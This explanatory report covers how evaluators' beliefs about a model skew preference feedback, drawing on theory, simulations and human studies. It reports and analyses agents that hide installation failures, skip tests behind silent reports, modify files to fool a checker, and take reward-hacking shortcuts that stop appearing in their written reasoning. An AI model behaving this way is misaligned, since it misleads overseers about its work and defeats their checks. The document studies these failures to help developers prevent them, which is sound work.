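Dandekar and colleagues derived a limit on the loss. They take a fixed set of comparisons and consider the best policy that any way of labeling them could produce, $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$. A belief is ideal if an evaluator who held it would give labels that lead to that policy. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the evaluator's estimate of one action's value and the ideal belief's estimate, and let $\pi^{\delta}_{\text{post}}$ be the policy that results from the evaluator's labels. With $J$ for a policy's expected total discounted reward, the theorem is

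$$J(\pi^{\delta}_{\text{post}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*_{\text{post}}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The theorem covers a simple setting in which each segment is one step long and the evaluator always prefers the action they believe is better. The policy is a table with a separate entry for each situation, and training produces a policy that is consistent with every comparison. The theorem does not extend to neural networks, where a wrong label in one situation can change behavior in others.

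For a belief error of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, the largest loss is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 80. Both figures are for an agent that faces the same choice at every step and gets it wrong each time. In an appendix, Dandekar and colleagues weight each error by how often the trained agent reaches that situation. With this weighting, the limit falls to 0.8 if the choice comes up only once, at the start of a task, which is four times the coding agent's loss in the example with the same belief error.

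The proof has a gap that matters when applying the result. The loss from a wrong label depends on the difference between the two actions' true values when $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$ takes all later actions. The proof replaces this difference with $\delta$, which is valid only if the actions have the same values under the ideal belief as under $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$. But the definition counts any belief that produces the right labels as ideal, however wrong its values are, and if several beliefs qualify, it uses the one closest to the evaluator's.

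In a variation on the coding example, the agent breaks something after every rewrite, and the comparisons cover only the choice between patching and rewriting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a rewrite is worth −0.9. An evaluator who expects 49% of rewrites to fail values one at +0.018 and prefers it to the patch. One who expects 51% to fail values it at −0.018 and prefers the patch. The second label is correct, so the belief behind it counts as ideal, although it is wrong by 49 percentage points. The two evaluators' values differ by 0.036, which would limit the agent's loss to 0.36, but the agent loses 0.9. The theorem holds if $\delta$ instead measures the distance from the true values under the best reachable policy. An evaluator can therefore agree with a colleague whose labels are right and still have beliefs that are far from right.

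Dandekar and colleagues extend the theorem to several errors by using only the largest. This doesn't cover cases where the evaluator undervalues one option and overvalues another in the same situation. Suppose a patch is worth 0 and a rewrite −0.9, but the evaluator rates the patch at −0.5, because they expect careless changes after it, and the rewrite at −0.4. Each estimate is off by only 0.5, but together the errors reverse the ranking, so the agent loses 0.9 each time it makes the choice. In general, the loss on one choice can reach the sum of the two errors, so a safe limit for many errors is twice the largest error, divided by $1-\gamma$.

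### Simulated evaluators in a gridworld

To test the effect outside this simple setting, Dandekar and colleagues simulated both the agent and the evaluator. The agent had to cross a 7-by-7 grid to a goal worth +200 while avoiding two cliff cells worth −200. It moved at random a fixed share of the time, which represented any limit on its abilities. The evaluator compared segments by assuming some rate of random moves, which could differ from the agent's actual rate. The table gives the average return after training, with the best result for each agent in bold.

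| Random moves the evaluator assumed | Agent: none | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. An unsteady agent trained by an evaluator who assumed steady play learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off. But for the agent with 30% random moves, the advantage of the correct belief was small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the top two results overlapped slightly.

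The agent that moved randomly 10% of the time did about twice as well when the evaluator assumed it never did. The theory doesn't explain this. An evaluator who imagines perfect play may see larger differences between segments and so give less noisy labels, and this benefit could outweigh the harm from a small error in the belief.

The table also shows that a smaller belief gap can make the result worse. For the agent that moved at random half the time, raising the evaluator's assumed rate of random moves from zero to 10% brought the assumption closer to the truth but worsened the result from −8.45 to −10.91. The same happened with the agent that moved at random 30% of the time. These results come from one small grid and one learning algorithm, but they are a reason to check how a partial correction of evaluators' beliefs affects the labels before assuming it has helped.

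### Evidence from people

Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people for a study that used videos from a driving simulator. They randomly assigned participants to watch an introductory video of a self-driving car driving well, one of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In both clips of a pair, the car drove the same route legally for the same length of time, but it drove more cautiously in one. For example, it might stay behind a slow car in one clip and overtake it in the other. The researchers told participants that their choices would help improve the car, so that they would think about what it might do in similar situations and after the clip ended.

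Attention checks left 146 people, and the researchers randomly dropped a few more to leave 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash will prefer more cautious driving about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the good driving).

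This evidence is weaker because the researchers removed participants and answers after showing the videos. If the crash changed who passed the checks or who felt extremely confident, the remaining groups may have differed for that reason. Dandekar and colleagues defend the confidence filter by arguing that unsure answers on online platforms often come from people who are rushing.

The videos also may not have worked by changing beliefs about this particular car. When asked which skills the car should learn, people who had seen the crash wrote comments that GPT-4 rated as showing more concern about safety, but a crash can also remind people that driving is dangerous in general. The study did not establish how well the car really drove or train it on the answers, so it cannot show which group gave better feedback.

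A larger experiment on beliefs about the environment gives firmer evidence that expectations affect feedback. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) asked 211 people, mostly students, to help a character called Elfie plan a route to a cookie without falling into holes. They randomly told participants either that the ground was stable or that the tiles near the holes were slippery. Participants never saw Elfie move, so they could not check the description.

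Each participant gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles that interrupted Elfie's plan and forced a new one. Shaheen and colleagues measured how close the resulting routes were to the best route on slippery ground and to the best route on stable ground. The table shows how much perceived danger and feedback changed, in standard deviations, when participants heard that the ground was safe rather than slippery. Negative numbers mean less perceived danger or less cautious feedback.

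| Effect of hearing that the ground was safe | Ground looked grassy | Ground looked icy |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of slipping | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Feedback, by way of perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Feedback, by other ways | −0.48 | −0.66 |

In total, one paragraph of text changed feedback by about one standard deviation, although the goal and the maps were the same. The 95% confidence intervals for the effect through perceived risk exclude zero in both settings (−0.92 to −0.29 for grass and −0.55 to −0.15 for ice). How much of the total effect came through perceived risk is less certain, because Shaheen and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random but not the perceived risk, which they measured with a single five-point question. Some participants may also have simply treated the description as an instruction about what feedback to give.

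The effect did not differ significantly among the three kinds of feedback. A developer therefore can't count on removing the influence of a false belief by replacing comparisons with corrections or an off switch. People who wrongly think a route is dangerous will choose against it, drag the plan away from it and block it.

The mistake here was about the ground, not Elfie, and the descriptions were much blunter than most real misconceptions. The driving study is closer to a belief gap, but its evidence is weaker. Together, the studies make it likely that evaluators' expectations about a model affect how they compare its unfinished work, but the size of the effect is unknown.

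### The model as it is, or as it could become

Dandekar and colleagues say evaluators should imagine the model as it will be after training, at the best level the comparisons can bring it to. Evaluators should assume perfect play only if the comparisons are unlimited and error-free and the model is capable of perfect play. Yet the researchers advise showing evaluators how the model behaves now, which is easier to observe but may differ from how it will behave after training.

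Suppose the coding agent fails after 60% of its rewrites today, and training that includes practice at connecting new code would cut this to 20%. An evaluator who goes by the current failure rate prefers the patch. The agent then rewrites less and less, gets little practice, and stays bad at rewrites, so it misses a possible gain of 0.6 per report. An evaluator who goes by the future failure rate prefers the rewrite, which loses 0.2 per report if the agent never improves. Counting only these two outcomes, preferring the rewrite is better on average if the chance of improvement is above 25%, since 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 × 0.2.

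Evaluators cannot estimate that chance, because it depends on what else the developer will train. If this round changes only the choice between patching and rewriting, evaluators should use the current failure rate. If it also trains the later steps, the developer should give evaluators a forecast, preferably based on how much the same behavior improved in earlier rounds.

Expecting too much of a model causes problems even when no person is involved. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) studied algorithms that score each possible action by letting some policy finish the task from there. If a reference policy finishes the task, and that policy is flawed or beyond what the learner can imitate, the learner can miss errors that build up later. They constructed a case where one action looked slightly better than another when the reference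 policy finished, but was far worse when the learner did. Always letting the learner finish avoids this but makes the learning problem much harder. They recommend having the reference policy finish some runs and the learner finish the others.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in training language models to do math. Each reasoning step was scored by how much it changed the chance that a second model, the "prover", would reach the right answer. A very strong prover can succeed from almost any step and a very weak one fails from almost any step, so both give a useful step and a restatement of the question scores of about zero. Scores based on the model's own chance of success add nothing to training that already rewards correct final answers. The most useful provers gave different scores to the model's good and bad steps, and some were weaker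 than the model. Training with scores from such provers improved accuracy by more than 6% over rewarding final answers alone.

Setlur and colleagues were looking for a score that speeds up learning, which is a different aim from having accurate beliefs. But their result suggests that evaluators with extreme opinions of a model have no reason to prefer a careful step to a sloppy one, whether they think the model can recover from anything or will fail regardless.

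Developers face a similar question when they interpret comparisons collected from several versions of a model. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, note that the usual regret-based method treats every run as if the best possible policy had produced it. Suppose the best policy gets more reward from option A than from option B, while a weaker policy gets more from B. Comparisons of their runs then conflict, and an algorithm without data on which policy produced each run will treat the conflict as randomness in the environment. Cho and colleagues therefore label each run with the policy that produced it and compute regret as $V^{\pi^*}(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, where $\pi$ is that policy.

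Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people mentally complete unfinished reasoning, and that a pessimistic view of how it will continue can reverse a preference, though they did not test this on people. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, their method won 36.6% of comparisons, adjusted for length, on a standard test of instruction following, against 23.9% for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common direct alignment algorithm. It also did better than DPO on most of the math tests, but there the preferred solutions were the ones with correct answers, so nobody's expectations affected the preferences. The gains are a reason to try the method, but they are not evidence that it describes how people judge. Recording which version of the model produced each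 output takes little effort and makes it possible to try the method later.

Where possible, developers can let the current model finish each run before evaluators compare them, so that evaluators don't have to imagine the rest. But if they see only one finish per run, evaluators may reward luck. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery ticket, which is a bad purchase even if it wins. If a rewrite earns +1 in 60% of cases and −10 in the other 40%, it will beat a patch worth 0 in most comparisons of finished runs, although it loses 3.4 on average. Evaluators can compare the options more fairly if they see several finishes from the same point and how often each occurs.

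When finishing the runs is too expensive, the instructions should tell evaluators whose continuation to assume. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training people to judge by summed reward or by regret worked well within one task, but in a new setting the training failed for one of the two, possibly because people were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were statistically significant only in some settings. The experiments did not include instructions about the agent's abilities, so a developer who adds such instructions should check on a small sample that they change the comparisons as intended.

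## Judging work the evaluator cannot fully see

Evaluators who see finished work don't have to predict how it will end, but they may still have to guess what happened along the way. A coding agent runs commands, edits files and reads web pages before it writes a short report. The evaluator may get only the report, or a log too long to read in the time allowed. Lang and Forré note that evaluators can face the same difficulty with work they see in full, such as a mathematical proof they aren't able to check. In all these cases, evaluators fill the gap with what they believe the model usually does. (Overlooking an error in plain view is a separate problem.)

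### A report that leaves out the tests

Suppose a tested fix is worth 10 to the user and an untested one is worth 2. The agent can send an open report, which includes the test output to prove that the tests ran. The output takes time to read, which lowers the value from 10 to 9. The agent can also send a silent report, which says only that the fix is done. The agent skipped the tests in 30% of its silent reports, but the evaluator believes it skipped them in 2%.

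This evaluator values a silent report at 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 2 = 9.84, but its true value is 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 2 = 7.6. The evaluator therefore prefers silent reports to open ones, and an agent that learns this preference loses 1.4 per job. Under the rule for comparisons with $\alpha = 1$, the evaluator picks the silent report about 70% of the time, compared with about 20% if they held the correct belief.

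If the evaluator believes that a share $q$ of silent reports hide skipped tests, it values a silent report at $10 - 8q$. A report that shows the evidence is worth 9, so the evaluator rewards silence whenever $q$ is below 12.5%. This threshold is the value lost by showing the evidence (1) divided by the value lost when the tests are skipped (8).

Too much suspicion causes the opposite mistake, as we can see by swapping the two rates.

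| Tests skipped in silent reports | Evaluator's belief | Silent report is worth | Silent report looks worth | Open report is worth | Evaluator prefers | Loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 7.6 | 9.84 | 9 | Silent | 1.4 |
| 2% | 30% | 9.84 | 7.6 | 9 | Open | 0.84 |

In the second row, the agent learns to attach test output to every report, although users would be better off trusting it.

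The loss in the first row can grow as training continues. The evaluator gives a silent report the same score whether or not the agent ran the tests, so the feedback does nothing to discourage skipping them. If anything else in the reward favors finishing sooner, such as a penalty on long runs, the agent will learn to skip tests more often. If it ends up skipping them every time, its reports will be worth 2, but the evaluator will still value them at 9.84. The best behavior, worth 10, is to run the tests every time and report silently. The agent can't learn this from feedback based only on its reports, because they look the same as those of an agent that never tests.

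### What training maximizes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the general problem. Let $\vec{s}$ be everything that happened in a run and $\vec{o}$ the part the evaluator observed, such as a log. The evaluator's belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ is the probability they assign to $\vec{s}$ after observing $\vec{o}$. The theory allows any belief, however the evaluator formed it. For an ideally rational evaluator, the paper derives the belief by Bayes' rule from how the environment works, what the log records, and a prior over the policies the model might have. That prior represents what the evaluator believes about the model, and it affects how they judge even a single run.

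If $G(\vec{s})$ is the true total reward of a run, the evaluator judges the run by the reward they expect given the log:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}\,')$$

Here $\vec{o}$ is the log that $\vec{s}$ produces. The evaluator compares two logs by the usual rule, using these expected rewards. The learning algorithm treats each preference as a comparison of what really happened, as if the evaluator had seen everything. If the same events always produce the same log, then with enough comparisons the algorithm learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant. Training then maximizes the policy's average apparent reward, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, instead of its average true reward, $J(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues note that direct alignment algorithms such as DPO have the same problem.

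They measure the evaluator's mistake about a run with two quantities, of which at least one is always zero:

$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^{+}$ is the overestimation error and $E^{-}$ the underestimation error. In the first row of the table, the evaluator overestimates each untested silent report by 7.84 and underestimates each tested one by 0.16. Averaged over all silent reports, the overestimation is 2.352 and the underestimation 0.112. The difference is 2.24, which is also the difference between 9.84 and 7.6. The same relation holds for any policy, with bars for averages:

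$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The main theorem follows from this equation. Suppose training settles on a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't. This policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the best policy, so the difference, apparent reward minus true reward, is larger for it. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both.

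Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation: the policy looks better than the best policy, and the evaluator overestimates it more. The second is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real reward compared with the best policy, and the evaluator underestimates it less. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. If we hold the rate of skipped tests fixed, so that the agent chooses only between silent and open reports, the first row of the table is deceptive inflation and the second is overjustification.

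"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator and doesn't require intent. The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that training finds the policy with the highest apparent reward. It also assumes that evaluators weigh the possibilities consistently, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic.

The theorem gives no estimate of how much reward training loses, and overestimation alone does not prove that training has gone wrong. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the evaluator overrates the chosen action, but that action is still the best available. In another, the evaluator underrates the chosen action, but training has passed over a better one that the evaluator could not distinguish from a disastrous one. An auditor who finds that evaluators overrate a behavior should therefore also check how they rate the alternatives.

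### Hidden errors and needless logs

In two software-installation examples, the evaluator's belief determines which mistake training produces. In the first, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages suppressed, so that a failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. A hidden failure reduces the user's payoff by a further $r$.

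When the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator believes with probability $p_H$ that the agent hid a failure. Such a log looks worth $1 - p_H(5 + r)$, while a failure in plain view is worth −4. Suppressing errors therefore looks better than showing them whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is 83%, so an evaluator who thinks that 80% of such logs hide a failure would still reward hiding it. The threshold is much higher than the 12.5% for silent test reports because the agent's alternative here is to show a failure, rather than a success worth 9.

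The table gives average rewards with $r = 1$ for two combinations of the chance of success and the evaluator's suspicion $p_H$. The behavior that training selects is in bold.

| After the drivers, the agent | True (50% success) | Apparent (50% suspicion) | True (10% success) | Apparent (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
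| Installs CUDA, hiding errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the case with a 50% chance of success, the agent learns to hide errors. In the case with a 10% chance, it should stop after installing the drivers, but the suspicious evaluator mistakes stopping for a hidden failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

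A more trusting evaluator wouldn't solve this. When the evaluator's suspicion is below 83%, the agent attempts the installation with errors suppressed. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while an attempt with errors suppressed leaves it only if the installation fails and otherwise shows a success. The attempt therefore always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, so the agent won't learn to stop whatever fixed belief the evaluator holds.

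In the second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a mathematics library. The reward figures behind Lang and colleagues' formula are +5 for success and −1 for failure. By default, the installer reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The agent can also choose a detailed log that proves success, but the user doesn't want to read it, which costs $r$. Let $p$ be the chance of success and $p_D$ the evaluator's belief that a log with no mention of NumPy means a successful installation. When the default installation is truly the best choice, the agent learns to skip NumPy if

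$$p_D > \frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5}$$

and to produce the detailed log if $p_D$ is lower. With a 50% chance of success and $r = 1$, the threshold is 30%. The default installation is worth 2 on average, the detailed one 1.5, and skipping 0. Training never selects the default, whatever the evaluator believes, because skipping leaves the same log as a success without the risk of a visible failure.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training reward models on a simulated evaluator's answers, with a 50% chance of success and many combinations of belief and penalty. In the CUDA example, the learned behavior always switched where they predicted. In the NumPy example, it differed from the prediction in four cases. These results confirm the algebra, but because the evaluator was simulated, they aren't evidence about how people judge logs.

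Evaluators cannot always avoid these failures by answering more cleverly, as Lang and colleagues show with a simple case. A good outcome and a worse one look identical to the evaluator. The best action usually leads to the good outcome but occasionally leads to a third one, which looks different. A second action always leads to the worse outcome, and a third action always leads to the third outcome. If the evaluator prefers the appearance shared by the first two outcomes, training selects the second action, because it produces that appearance every time. If the evaluator prefers the third outcome, training selects the third action. Either way, training passes over the best action, and fixing this requires letting the evaluator see more.

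### When knowing the model can replace seeing its work

Accurate beliefs can still make up for much missing information. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows the model's policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, then $J_{\text{obs}} = J$, meaning the evaluator's scores are right on average. Even an evaluator who sees nothing could score a policy correctly by working out its expected reward.

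The proof works because the errors cancel. Take the agent that skips the tests in 30% of its silent reports. An evaluator who knows this rate values every silent report at 7.6, which overrates the untested 30% by 5.6 each and underrates the tested 70% by 2.4 each. Averaged over all silent reports, the overrating and the underrating are both 1.68, so they cancel. The evaluator correctly prefers open reports, worth 9, without looking at a hidden log. When full logs take a lot of work to review, telling evaluators the true rate can prevent the wrong preference with little effort.

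However, a score that is right on average can still be wrong for each report. The evaluator gives tested and untested fixes the same score of 7.6, so their feedback cannot teach the agent to run the tests. The scores can still help a developer choose between versions of the agent. If another version skips tests in only 10% of its silent reports, an evaluator who knows both rates will give those reports 9.2, which is correct on average.

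The result also requires the evaluator to have the right belief about every candidate policy. In practice, evaluators judge outputs from one version of the policy, and training uses their judgments to move to another. Lang and colleagues call the assumption that the evaluator knows the policy unrealistic, and their NumPy example shows how accurate beliefs can fail. Suppose the agent always uses the default installation, which is the best behavior. A log with no errors then always means success, and an evaluator who has learned this trusts such logs completely. But skipping NumPy, the worst behavior, produces the same log every time, so training on this evaluator's feedback teaches the agent to skip it. If the evaluator notices and stops trusting such logs, the next round teaches the agent to produce the detailed log, which is better than skipping NumPy but worse than the default installation.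 The agent ends up worse than it started, even though the evaluator was right about it at the start of each round.

Feedback on the test reports can become wrong more gradually. Suppose the agent skips tests in 2% of its silent reports and the evaluator knows it. The evaluator is right to prefer silent reports, and training makes them more common. But this feedback doesn't keep the skipping rate at 2%, and once the rate rises above 12.5%, the preference is wrong. Even if the evaluator's belief is then corrected, a reward model trained on the old comparisons will keep favoring silence until the developer collects new comparisons or retrains it without the old ones.

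### Training that removes the evidence

Experiments with language models have produced failures of this kind. Lang and Forré cite work by Denison and colleagues (2024), in which a model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so the evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models could mislead people with limited time or skill into overrating the models' answers and programs. These results don't show how much the evaluators' general opinion of the model contributed to their errors, since the evaluators could also have misjudged the work because it was hard to check.

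Training can also remove evidence that evaluators rely on. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures.

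| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who counted mentions would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer, but the solutions themselves indicated the opposite. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

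This change could make an evaluator's correct belief about the model wrong, although no such belief caused it. Suppose that throughout training, one solution in five takes a shortcut, and the reasoning never mentions a shortcut that the model didn't take. Among solutions whose reasoning mentions no shortcut, 2.7% would contain one at the start of training and 8.3% by the end. An evaluator who still relied on the correct rate from the start would underestimate the risk by a factor of about three.

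Models can also learn to leave shortcuts out of their reasoning under a more ordinary penalty. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behavior. The models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described solving the problem. Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that penalizing only the violations a monitor detects can favor those it misses.

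### What to show evaluators

The most reliable remedy is to make the evidence easier to read, because this works whatever evaluators believe. If reading the test output took 0.25 units of effort instead of 1, evaluators would reward silence only when their belief was below about 3%, instead of 12.5%. Developers can often do this by having the system that runs the tests attach a one-line result to every report. The agent then can't leave the result out or make it up, and the evaluator no longer has to guess whether the tests ran.

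When reading every full log is impractical, evaluators can check a random share of them and score those jobs on what the logs show. Lang and colleagues mention mixing full observations with partial ones, which take fewer resources, as a possible approach. If evaluators check 10% of the silent jobs, a tested fix earns on average 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points more than an untested one. This discourages the agent from skipping tests only if skipping them gains it less than 0.8 points elsewhere in the reward, for instance by finishing sooner. The reward model also has to receive the logs as input. Otherwise it is trained on identical reports with different scores and learns to predict their average.

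Evaluators could also ask the model what it did, but this helps only if it answers truthfully, and Lang and colleagues consider getting truthful answers an unsolved problem. A learning algorithm that is given evaluators' beliefs can correct these errors in some cases. When a step stays hidden, a developer can still calculate the skip rate at which evaluators' preference between reports switches, as in the test example, and ask evaluators how often they think the model skips that step. If their answers and the rate found in the checked logs fall on opposite sides of this threshold, the evaluators are rewarding the wrong kind of report.

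## Looking for errors in a model believed to make few

An evaluator's belief about a model can affect whether they find its errors, even when all the information they need is on the screen. Someone who expects few errors may stop looking sooner and want more proof before calling something wrong. Most of the evidence comes from airport security and medical screening, where people search for things that are rarely there.

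### Rare targets

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search simulated baggage scans for tools. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that people missed 7% of the tools when half of the scans contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses as targets become rarer the low-prevalence effect.

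Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

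Kunar describes two likely causes. When targets are rare, people stop searching earlier, and they also need stronger evidence before they report one.

### From an expected error rate to a threshold

Signal detection theory describes the second cause. Suppose a number $x$ represents the evaluator's impression of how likely an answer is to be flawed. It is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for sound answers and a higher mean, $d'$, for flawed ones. The larger $d'$ is, the better the evaluator can tell the two kinds apart.

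The evaluator flags an answer when $x$ passes a threshold. Let $p$ be the share of answers they believe are flawed, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of missing a flaw, and $C_{\text{FA}}$ the cost of a false alarm, meaning a flag on a sound answer. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

$$x^{*} = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}\right)$$

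If $d' = 2$ and a missed flaw is as bad as a false alarm, an evaluator who expects 20% of answers to be flawed sets the threshold at $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 4 = 1.69$. One who expects 2% sets it at $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 49 = 2.95$. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers, 200 of which are flawed.

| Share of flaws the evaluator expects | Threshold | Flaws caught | Sound answers flagged | Total mistakes |
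|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.95 | 34 (17%) | 1 | 167 |
| 20% (correct) | 1.69 | 124 (62%) | 36 | 112 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 168 (84%) | 127 | 159 |

The three evaluators are equally good at telling flawed answers from sound ones. Even the evaluator with the correct belief misses 38% of the flaws, because flagging answers at a lower threshold would add more false alarms than it would prevent misses.

A higher threshold explains only part of the mammography result. False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, a difference that was not statistically significant. If only the threshold had changed, a fall of that size would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. The radiologists probably also searched less thoroughly in the clinic, although these figures are too imprecise to show how much this added to the misses.

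### What the labels teach a reward model

Suppose the flaw is an invented citation, and a reward model is trained on these labels to predict how often evaluators approve answers with and without one. Evaluators who correctly expect a 20% flaw rate approve 38% of the flawed answers and 95% of the sound ones. Those who expect 2% approve 83% and 99.8%. If the predicted chance of approval is used as the reward, an invented citation lowers the reward by about 0.57 with the first group's labels and 0.17 with the second's. If any citation, real or invented, also adds 0.3 to the reward for thoroughness, training on the first group's labels still discourages inventing citations, but training on the second's encourages it.

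Without such a competing reward, training on either set of labels moves the model toward sound answers. The result also depends on the scale of the reward. Many reward models output log-odds, and on that scale the difference between flawed and sound answers is larger with the trusting evaluators (4.9 against 3.5). But a reward model needs a great many labels to learn this difference, because these evaluators flag only about one sound answer in 620.

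The labels are least reliable for subtle flaws. If an obvious flaw has a $d'$ of 3 and a subtle one a $d'$ of 1, an evaluator using the threshold of 1.69 catches 90% of the obvious flaws and 24% of the subtle ones. With the threshold of 2.95, those rates fall to 52% and 3%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a similar outcome in AI-generated research, where agents trained on systematically flawed supervision will tend to make the errors that human review is unlikely to catch.

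*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that measured how much of this bias reaches a trained model. Workers on a medical labeling platform judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, a sign of cancer. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabeled images. When the practice images mixed in among them also had 20% blasts, the combined yes-or-no judgments of nine people missed 28% of the blasts. An image classifier trained on those labels missed 24%. The classifier was not a reward model, but it inherited most of the bias in its labels.

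Adding evaluators does not always help. If three evaluators who each catch 17% of flaws judge independently and the majority decides, together they catch only 8%. Three who each catch 62% would catch 68%. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in earlier data from students, who missed 51.1% of blasts when only 10% of images showed one. Majority votes of seven students missed even more. When evaluators trust a model too much, it is better to treat an answer as flawed if even one of them flags it. Three evaluators who each catch 17% would then catch 43% and wrongly flag about 0.5% of sound answers.

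### Rare in fact, or only believed to be rare

In the baggage and mammography studies, targets really were rare, so the results don't show what a mistaken belief would do. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, showed blood cells to 25 novices and 21 medical professionals and, partway through, reduced the share of blasts from 50% to 20% without telling them. Both groups became more reluctant to report a blast when they received feedback after every image. Neither group changed significantly without feedback, so rarity apparently had an effect only when people could learn about it.

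The professionals who started without feedback were reluctant to report blasts from the start, even though half of the images then showed one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the professionals expected blasts to be rare because of their work. Evaluators who move to a new model may likewise keep a threshold that suited the old one.

Evidence on the effect of telling people the rate is less consistent. Trueblood and colleagues (2021) told participants the share of blasts before each block of images, gave no feedback during the blocks, and found the low-prevalence effect in both novices and experts. But the stated shares were accurate, so participants' beliefs changed along with the actual rate. Since Lyu and colleagues found no effect when the rate changed unannounced, the announcement may have caused the effect. Littlefair and colleagues isolated belief by giving three groups of radiologists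 different information about prevalence before they read the same chest X-rays. According to Lyu and colleagues, the information did not significantly change how many abnormal cases the radiologists caught, but it reduced how often they correctly cleared normal ones.

The difference may arise because the chest radiologists had to read every X-ray whatever they expected, so the information could change little except their threshold. An evaluator with a queue of long answers, however, can skip checking a citation. If this explanation is right, evaluators' beliefs about a model should do the most damage where checking is optional.

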